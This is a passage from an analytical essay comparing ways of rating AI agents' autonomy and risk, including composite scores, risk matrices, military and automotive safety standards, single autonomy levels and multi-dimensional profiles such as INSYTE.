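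For the 18 ordered pairs, any weighted sum with positive weights gives the same order, as long as higher grades get higher numbers. For each of the 25 unranked pairs, the order depends on which positive weights are chosen. Each application in such a pair is higher than the other on at least one attribute, so it comes out ahead when that attribute gets nearly all the weight.

This proves that the grades alone don't determine a complete ranking, but the applications in an unranked pair may still differ in autonomy, and some choices of weights may be more sensible than others. For example, Langflow has higher grades than GraphRAG on four attributes, and the pair is unranked only because Langflow has a display while GraphRAG just keeps logs. With the codes 1 to 3 and a weight of 1 for every other attribute, observability would need a weight above 7 to put GraphRAG ahead, which few people would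 defend.

Without observability, dominance orders 32 pairs instead of 18, and the number of unranked pairs falls from 25 to 11. The raters found this attribute hard to grade, so the 14 pairs it leaves unranked depend on a rather shaky distinction between logs and displays. Whether people can see what an agent is doing still matters, but this suggests that better grading could settle some disputes that seem to be about weights.

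Ranking by dominance also assumes that the grades are correct. Cihon and colleagues' description suggests that GraphRAG and Dream Team should both have the middle grade for human involvement. With those grades, there would still be 18 ordered pairs, but h2oGPT would rank above Dream Team, and GPT-Academic would no longer rank above GraphRAG. Even a correct ordering ranks the applications by autonomy, not by the harm they could do.

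### A composite score for banks

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula that does choose weights. Banks already keep inventories of their statistical models and sort them into tiers, with stricter checks for the more important ones. The formula would do the same for AI agents:

$$R = 0.6 \times (I \times A) + 0.4 \times T$$

Impact, $I$, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy, $A$, runs from 1, where a person must approve every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score, $T$, is the sum of the points for each tool, capped at 20. Points range from 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data to 5 for one that can do something irreversible, such as a wire transfer.

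The highest possible score is 38. Agents at 28.5 or above are in the top risk tier, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in the middle, and the rest are in the lowest. One agent in the sample inventory coordinates trades, with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13:

$$R = 0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 13 = 30 + 5.2 = 35.2$$

The cap on the tool score helps keep an agent from scoring high just because it has many tools. Another agent in the inventory, which is fairly harmless, searches company documents with 60 read-only tools. If the formula added 0.5 points for each tool to $I \times A$, this agent would score 32. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and is in the lowest tier.

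The formula does much worse with a dangerous agent that needs approval. Take an agent with an impact of 9, an autonomy of 1 and four tools for irreversible actions, which bring its tool score to 20:

$$R = 0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 20 = 5.4 + 8 = 13.4$$

This agent is in the lowest tier too. Raising its impact to 10 would raise its score only to 14.0, so no agent with an autonomy of 1 can score above that tier. An agent that only writes recommendations for a human decision-maker (impact 5), with no review of its individual steps (autonomy 5) and one read-only tool, scores 15.2, which is barely enough for the middle tier.

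An agent's tier determines how much testing it needs. Agents in the top tier must pass tests with malicious instructions and with extreme values for every tool, while agents in the lowest tier need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. A bank could therefore skip the tougher tests for an agent with four tools whose actions cannot be undone, because somebody has to click "approve" before each action.

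If $I \times A$ is proportional to expected harm, lowering autonomy from 5 to 1 removes four fifths of the harm. This may be right for a careful approver. An approver who misses half of the bad actions would remove only half of the harm, so $A$ would have to be 2.5, which would give our agent 21.5 points and put it in the middle tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't base their five values of $A$ on how often people catch mistakes.

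The formula also counts oversight twice. Its description of impact 10 is direct write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". If the bank added an approval step to the trading agent, its autonomy would fall from 5 to 1, and its impact could no longer be 10. The bank might even decide that the agent now only recommends trades, which is impact 5. The score would then fall from 35.2 to 8.2, compared with 11.2 if the impact grade had stayed put. The multiplication by $A$ does most of the damage here, but the overlap makes it worse. (Irreversible access counts twice as well, since it raises both the impact grade and the tool score.)

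None of this shows up in the sample inventory of 17 agents, because its three agents with an autonomy of 1 all have an impact of 2, and the four with the highest impact have an autonomy of 4 or 5. Real companies may well do the opposite and require approval for the agents that could do the most harm.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

Safety engineers have long argued about combined scores, mostly in debates about risk matrices. A risk matrix is a table that grades hazards by how often they happen and how bad they are, and gives each combination of grades a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and they can rate a smaller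 risk above a larger one.

Krisper repeats Cox's example of two machines that leak fuel. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. An older US military matrix would arguably rate the small leak as medium and the big one as high. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the big one.

Cox's most serious result is that, for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its ratings lead to worse decisions than chance would. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out the simplest case. The matrix grades frequency and severity as either low or high. Two lows make a low risk, two highs make a high risk, and one of each makes a medium risk. Suppose that both quantities run from 0 to 1, high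 starts at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity.

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 (low) | 0.40 (low) | Low | 0.14 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B is more than twice as large a risk.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens outside invented examples by building a matrix for 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix still ranked the risks in its medium category above those in its low category, though the low category covered a thousandfold range. The reversal appeared only after the researchers added artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but was limited in this case, and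 that people should use matrices to inform their decisions but not to determine them.

AI agents also seem likely to have opposed factors, with one high where the other is low. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern wherever people have worked to make the worst accidents rare. A company creates the same pattern when it adds approvals to its most dangerous agents, which then have high impact and low autonomy. It is most important for a composite score to place these agents correctly.

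Many matrices are also coloured inconsistently, so that some red cells are less risky than some yellow ones. A review of published examples, summarised in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, found this fault in most of the papers it examined. More care can fix the colouring, but it can't prevent the loss of detail that comes from grouping many different risks into a few grades.

### What each rule assumes

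A sum is only one way to combine grades. The table applies four rules to AutoTx and Composio. The last rule uses three minimum standards that a buyer might set: the application can't run arbitrary code, can't change its host machine, and consults a person at least before it ends.

| Rule | AutoTx | Composio | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 11 | Steps are equally large, and a good grade can make up for a bad one |
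| Product | 48 | 27 | A grade of 3 is three times a grade of 1, and each part scales all the others |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | Only the worst grade matters, and a 3 is equally serious on every attribute |
| Minimum standards | Fails one | Fails all three | Each part has its own limit, and strength elsewhere can't excuse a failure |

Multiplying the scores for actions and environment makes sense because each matters more when the other is high. An agent that can only talk does little more harm on an open machine than on a closed one, but adding the scores would still give it two more points on the open machine. Cihon and colleagues suggest that future levels should reflect such dependencies between attributes.

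Multiplying all five grades is harder to justify. If the company coded them 0 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, seven of the ten scores would be zero. Langflow has the top grade on four attributes but would score zero because it has a display. Krisper finds a similar flaw in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method in which easier detection lowers the risk number even though the hazard is no smaller.

The *ARC* framework uses the maximum score so that low-risk scores can't cancel out a high-risk one. It scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts an agent in the highest tier. Its example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it handles regulated data. The framework also calculates an average to separate medium from low risk, but under the current rules the average never changes the result. An agent with no 3s can reach the threshold of 1.5 only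 if it has some 2s, and one 2 already makes it medium-risk.

The maximum doesn't overlook a high grade, but it ranks systems poorly. It puts nine of the ten AutoGen applications at the top, all except GraphRAG, so it barely helps the company's inspector tell them apart. *ARC* itself places the decision-support system, with 17 points, in the same tier as a fully autonomous agent with 28. *ARC* responds to the charge of being too restrictive by arguing that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards. That is a good reason to flag each high grade, but a weaker reason to treat one high grade the same as five.

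Minimum standards don't rank systems, but they show a developer what to change. Only GraphRAG, of the ten systems, passes the buyer's test. AutoTx would pass if it consulted a person before ending, and Composio would need three changes. A buyer could also write a standard that accepts one protection in place of another, such as either a container or some human involvement. Five of the ten would then pass: Dream Team, GraphRAG, AutoTx, h2oGPT and GPT-Academic. The buyer would still be making a judgement about trade-offs, but would have stated it in words that others can dispute.

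With only two scores to combine, an organisation can judge every combination separately. The US Department of Defense does this in its system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, whose latest amendment is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to the standard, nobody can reliably estimate how often software will fail. It therefore gives each combination of the severity of a possible accident and the software's degree of control an index from 1 (strictest) to 5, which determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software.

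The strictest requirements apply when the software acts alone and nobody can safely step in before an accident. The requirements are lower if somebody else has to complete the software's command and independent backups exist. But where an accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, the index falls only from 1 to 2. Engineers can then skip only the code analysis, and must still analyse the requirements, architecture and design and carry out in-depth safety tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, by contrast, puts every agent that needs approval in the lowest tier, whether or not backups exist.

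Neither adding nor multiplying the standard's two category numbers would reproduce this table. Catastrophic severity (category 1) combined with software whose commands somebody else must complete (category 3) gives an index of 2. Marginal severity (category 3) combined with fully autonomous software (category 1) gives an index of 3. Both cases have the same sum and product, but the standard treats the first, which could be fatal, more strictly. But such tables grow fast. This one has 20 cells, while a table for Cihon and colleagues' five attributes, each with three levels, would need 3⁵ = 243.

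### Weights for a stated purpose

Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them. Anyone defending a combined score can follow this advice by stating the score's purpose and deriving the weights from that purpose.

Adding scores can sometimes be justified. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, adds grades for the severity of a hazard, the driver's exposure to it and how controllable it is. Krisper objects that ordinal grades can't be added, but also describes these scales as logarithmic. If each step on every scale stood for the same multiple, such as ten, adding the grades would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. A severity of 1,000 and a frequency of 100 would have grades of 3 and 2, and their sum, 5, would correspond to a risk of 100,000. This justification depends on whether the steps are that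 regular. Nobody has shown such regularity for the step from logs to no logs, or from prepared tools to any code.

Weights can also come from what mistakes cost. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, design a matrix for weather warnings and illustrate the method with a fictional town on a river. For each flood height, the townspeople say how much worse a missed flood would be than a false alarm. The probability at which forecasters should issue a warning is then

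$$p = \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

where $c_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_m$ the cost of a miss. At 3 metres the river covers a causeway, the two mistakes are equally bad, and the threshold is 50%. At 4 metres the school has to close, a miss is three times worse, and the threshold is 25%. At 6 metres, when floodwater cuts off a third of the town, a miss is four times worse and the threshold is 20%.

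The townspeople also judge how important it is to get each decision right, in the ratio 1:3:10, and Taggart and Wilke use these weights to score the forecasters. To prevent absurd results, the warning level can never fall when a flood becomes more likely or more severe. The overall warning is the highest level warranted by any of the flood heights, so this is a maximum rule with a reason for each threshold.

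The company with the invoice agent could set its approval rule the same way. Suppose a check costs 10 euros of the clerk's time and always catches a false bill, and that the company can't recover money it has paid out by mistake. A bill for 3,000 euros is then worth checking if the chance that it is false is above 1 in 300. For a bill of 200 euros, the chance would have to be above 1 in 20. The rule combines the amount at stake with the chance that the agent is wrong, and the company can compare both with its records. If the clerk caught only half the false bills, the thresholds would double.

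The result holds only for this company and this decision. A supplier who depends on prompt payment would put a higher cost on delays.

A company can also break the tie between AutoTx and Composio according to what it needs to decide. If it is choosing which application to isolate before a trial run, it has good reason to weight actions and environment heavily and should start with Composio. If it wants to know where users most need a better view of what the agents are doing, it should start with AutoTx, since Composio already has a display.

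## What is gained and lost by reporting a single level?

A company that keeps its grades separate still has to give customers and officials a shorter summary, and most schemes use a single level. The first advantage of a single level is that it gives people a shared vocabulary. When an engineer, an insurer and a road official discuss a Level 3 car, they all mean one that drives itself but may prompt a person to take over. Porter and colleagues want to replace single levels, but acknowledge that levels have helped people compare systems and plan their development. They list single-level schemes in ten sectors, including farming, mining, rail and space. The vocabulary works well within an industry that has agreed on definitions, but the same level can mean something different in another industry, as the Level 3 car and the Level 3 ship show.

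A level can also mark when a legal duty begins. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that regulators who can't distinguish degrees of autonomy may apply the same standards to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and leaving others with too little oversight. Some US states have written SAE International's J3016 levels into legislation. But Britain's self-driving test shows that a legal trigger needs only one clear threshold, not a scale. A trigger is also weak if manufacturers assign the levels themselves, as they do under J3016.

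The third advantage is speed. Somebody comparing ten products is unlikely to study eight scores for each, but can take in a single number at a glance. This helps only if the number contains the information they need, and experience with cars is mixed.

### Labels and product names

Carmakers describe some features as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", which Porter and colleagues attribute to regulatory uncertainty about the definition of Level 3. The plus signs suggest a more advanced product, but the driver still has to watch the road, as in any Level 2 car. Defenders of the levels can fairly reply that these labels break the standard's rules, but the labels still suggest that Level 2 covers products that companies and buyers want to tell apart.

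Product names can mislead people more directly. Porter and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Eric Teoh on how drivers perceived five Level 2 systems, and report that the name "Autopilot" led people to think a system was safer than they had reason to believe. This is better evidence against brand names than against levels. All five systems were Level 2, so a driver who saw only the level would have had no reason to trust one more than another.

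Even six levels may be too many for the general public. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, reports that consumers are often confused about what automated cars can do. It proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That supports using a single label, but a much simpler one than SAE International's. Level 3 would be hard to label this way, because its user may stop watching the road but still has to take over on request.

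People who use AI agents have similar trouble. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. The label "Level 4" would not have helped them much, but with "approver", Feng and colleagues' name for the user's role at that level, they would at least have known what to do.

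### The Defense Science Board's advice

The best-known official rejection of levels is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary. The task force reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded, concluded that they did little to help people design systems, and recommended that the department abandon levels altogether.

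The task force had two main objections to levels. First, they direct attention to the computer, although the result depends on how the computer and its operators work together. Second, they suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone might be at two levels at once, following its route without help while a person operates its camera. The task force traced much of the trouble to a misreading of Sheridan's scale, which he meant as a description of how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The armed forces treated the levels as steps in a development plan, and according to the task force, this produced designs that performed particular functions well but coped badly with surprises.

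Its replacement has no levels. Designers examine a system from three angles:

- **Who does what:** They divide the thinking between people and computers for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander.
- **When:** They consider how that division changes between the start, the main part and the end of a mission.
- **At what cost:** They examine five trade-offs. For example, software that performs best on expected missions may adapt poorly to unexpected ones.

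The task force gives examples of neglected trade-offs. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. These figures show that a more autonomous aircraft can need more people. They don't show that using levels caused these problems, since poor planning could have led to the same result without them.

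The task force's purpose also matters, because the department had asked it to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively. One of its complaints was that levels fed fears of uncontrolled machines, but a regulator might not consider that a fault. The three-part framework also doesn't produce anything a regulator could use as a threshold, because it helps people design systems rather than classify them.

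### Do levels help designers?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had their own dispute about levels a few years later, and the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to it. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted more detailed models rather than an end to levels. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote the sharpest reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

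The dispute was about whether a system's level of automation can predict how well people will perform with it, which a designer would want to know when choosing a level. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues analyzed 18 experiments, and their results seemed to show that it can. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people less aware of what was happening and worse at coping when the automation failed.

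Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only 4 of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. They compared the rank correlation between automation and routine performance in those four and in their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. The correlation was 1 in one experiment, −0.82 in another and 0 in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, operators also became more aware of the situation as automation increased, the opposite of the general finding.

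Five experiments on different jobs are too few to show that levels have no effect on experts. Rank correlations are also crude when an experiment compares only a few levels. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves question the ranking method, which they took from the 2014 analysis. But the results undermine any confident claim that a designer can predict an expert's performance from a level.

Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on flight automation. Several airlines had trained pilots with a strict hierarchy of levels, then dropped it because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. Three features that are each on or off give eight combinations, and there is no obvious way to rank "autopilot only" against "throttle only". Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling,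 where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. That was only one group's opinion, but its members were trying to automate a real job.

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defends levels as "handy" and says researchers shouldn't discard them before they have something better. He also cites SAE International's adoption of levels as evidence of their value. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise argues that researchers can make the underlying model more useful for design by simplifying some parts and elaborating others. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a more detailed model needs more data on human performance, which researchers have failed to collect in 65 years. They also think that waiting for a replacement discourages people from looking for one.

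Kaber's argument seems stronger for public labels than for design, because regulators have to tell people something about a system, while engineers can work without a theory of levels. Regulators still shouldn't use a level to predict how well people will cope. Endsley argues in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over when needed. If one Level 3 car needs its driver's help every hour and another Level 3 car needs it once a year, the second driver is probably less prepared.

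### Four scores for an AI agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. *Autonomy* is how far an agent acts without outside direction, and *efficacy* is its power to affect its surroundings. *Goal complexity* ranges from a single direct aim to many subgoals the agent has to balance. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

Efficacy carries the impact and environment parts of other schemes. To find it, a rater judges how much the agent can change its environment and how consequential that environment is:

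| Power to change the environment | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A robot that can make a few weak movements in a real room therefore scores 3, the same as an agent that fully controls a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a rough guide and say it may need different weights, or extra factors such as speed and reversibility.

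Much of today's software fits none of the three environments. When the invoice agent pays a small bill, it isn't in a simulation, it doesn't handle physical objects, and no person passes on its instructions. If its power is intermediate, it could score 3 or 4 depending on which environment the rater considers closest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel meet the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They describe it as working mainly through people but also directly through other software, and give it a 3.

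| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score but different efficacy scores. Reporting only the autonomy level would group a program that can only play a board game with one that can operate a computer.

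A regulator can learn something different from each score. Autonomy suggests how closely people should monitor an agent, from periodic reviews at level 1 to continuous monitoring at level 4. Efficacy suggests how strong the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check the agent's work, and generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough. Some judgements need more than one score. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless, among other things, the agent's efficacy is wholly contained.

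A profile also goes out of date. A model's scores can change greatly after a developer gives it new tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reassessing each deployment regularly. A single level has this problem too, but a profile has four scores to reassess.

### Eight scores in INSYTE

Porter and colleagues think that four scores are still too few. Their framework, INSYTE, scores a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions in four pairs:

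- **Design:** how little of its method people have specified, and how well it adapts to uncertainty and change.
- **Functionality:** how many kinds of task it performs, and how complex they are.
- **Environment:** how varied its surroundings are, and how quickly they change.
- **Independence:** how little it needs people to intervene, and how little they have to monitor it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy score combines the last two. INSYTE separates them as follows:

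| Score | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Needs people continuously | People monitor it continuously |
| 1 | Needs frequent help, or only informs a person's decision | People check it regularly as it works |
| 2 | Needs occasional help to work at its best, or directs a person's decision | People check it in exceptional cases |
| 3 | Needs minimal help, and only in extended operation | People assess each finished job |
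| 4 | Needs only occasional help, even in extended operation | People audit it regularly afterwards |
| 5 | Needs no help | People investigate only after an incident |

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Porter and colleagues apply INSYTE to four versions of CLARA, an assistant that phones patients to ask, for example, about complications after surgery. The third version holds the conversation and flags patients who need attention. The fourth can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine. From the third version to the fourth, independence from intervention rises from 4 to 5, while independence from oversight falls from 2 to 1 because clinicians have to review more of what the system does. A single autonomy level would hide one of these changes.

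The score of 5 is questionable, though. It should mean that nobody intervenes, but a clinician has to approve the fourth version's tests and prescriptions where regulation requires it. Separating intervention from oversight is useful, but raters still have to decide whether an approval counts as intervention or oversight.

A more sophisticated system may be less independent. Porter and colleagues also compare two components for automated cars, an emergency braking system and a system that negotiates busy junctions. The braking system scores 2 or less on adaptability and on both measures of functionality, while the junction system scores 5 on all three. But the junction system scores only 1 for independence from intervention, because it still needs frequent help, while the braking system scores 3.

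INSYTE has no score for how much harm an error could do. CLARA's new ability to prescribe medicine raises its score for the range of tasks from 2 to 4, but the ability to do several harmless things could raise it just as much. Porter and colleagues suggest using INSYTE to refine existing legal risk categories, which already reflect how critical a system's field of use is. Without such a category, the eight scores don't show whether a mistake would be minor or fatal.

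### What INSYTE's evaluators found

Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE on systems such as robotaxis, medical robots and an air traffic control tool. Half worked in healthcare, and half had at least ten years' experience. After the first seven had tried it, Porter and colleagues clarified the descriptions and added examples, and the other nine tried the new version.

Four of the seven evaluators (57%) found the process acceptably easy in the first round, compared with all nine in the second. These counts include evaluators who said it took "some effort". The hardest dimensions were adaptability and the two measures of functionality. In the second round, one evaluator still found adaptability "quite difficult", and another said the same of both measures of functionality. Some evaluators struggled to choose between levels 2 and 3. Another didn't know whether the user of a medical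 decision tool counted as part of the system.

Fifteen of the sixteen evaluators thought INSYTE could be useful in their work, above all for communication between people with different expertise. They were less sure that it could help settle legal liability, and none of them had a legal background. One evaluator pointed out that an "administrative" hospital tool may look low-risk but still be dangerous if it influences clinical decisions without enough supervision. A low level on a single scale could be falsely reassuring in the same way.

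These results show that people can complete the worksheet and like the outcome. Porter and colleagues didn't report whether two people scoring the same system independently would agree, which Cihon and colleagues measured for their five attributes. They also didn't test whether people make better decisions with eight scores than with one level.

### The cost of a profile

INSYTE's eight dimensions, with six possible scores each, allow 6⁸ = 1,679,616 patterns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scores allow 6⁴ = 1,296. A regulator could write rules that each cover many INSYTE patterns, since it couldn't consider every pattern separately. For example, a rule could require a licence for any system that scores at least 4 for both independence from intervention and the pace of change in its environment. That rule would cover 186,624 patterns, or one ninth of the total.

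Choosing the rule is difficult because someone has to justify setting the threshold at 4 rather than 3, and treating these two dimensions as more important than the other six. A profile makes that choice visible, but someone still has to make it. Porter and colleagues suggest that certain scores might trigger recertification, and even that regulators and insurers could calculate a global risk score from the patterns. That score would again be a single number, and someone would have to choose its weights.

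Profiles also take more work. One evaluator thought INSYTE needed a team of experts from different fields, which a small company may not have.

The usual picture of a profile can also mislead. INSYTE displays the eight scores on a radar chart, with axes that spread out from the centre and a line joining the scores. Evaluators particularly liked it. But the area inside the line depends on the order of the axes:

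$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 45^\circ\,(r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + \dots + r_8r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_8$ are the scores in order around the chart. If a system scores 5 on four dimensions and 0 on the others, its shape fills 37.5% of the chart when the four high scores are adjacent, but has no area when high and low scores alternate, because every product is then zero. A reader who judges systems by the size of the shape could therefore be badly misled.

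### Shorter reports that keep the important parts

One compromise is to report a level only for a specified task and environment. This is already necessary under J3016, where "Level 4" means little without the operational design domain. The compromise also answers the Defense Science Board's objection that a system can be at several levels at once, because each function can have its own level. However, a company could define the task narrowly enough to get a flattering level. A buyer should therefore ask for the level of every function, and ask what happens when the system leaves the specified environment.

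Another compromise is to report an impact grade and an oversight grade side by side. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples, autonomy and efficacy alone distinguish all four systems. Two six-step scales give 36 combinations, few enough for a regulator to discuss each one and set requirements for it. This works only if raters don't also lower the impact grade when a person approves each action.

Raising the invoice agent's approval limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros is a useful test of these formats:

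| Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single level (user's role) | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Level for a named task | Level 5 for bills up to 5,000 euros, Level 4 above | Level 5 for bills up to 50,000 euros, Level 4 above |
| Impact and oversight, for payments without approval | Medium impact, weak oversight | High impact, weak oversight |
| INSYTE | Eight scores | Perhaps one step more independence from intervention |

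The single level does not reflect the change. The level for a named task does, because the task description includes the limit. The pair reflects it if the boundary between medium and high impact lies between the two amounts, and the company or its regulator would have to decide where that boundary lies. INSYTE has four times as many scores as the pair, but it would show at most that the clerk is approving fewer bills, not that each unapproved payment can now be ten times as large.
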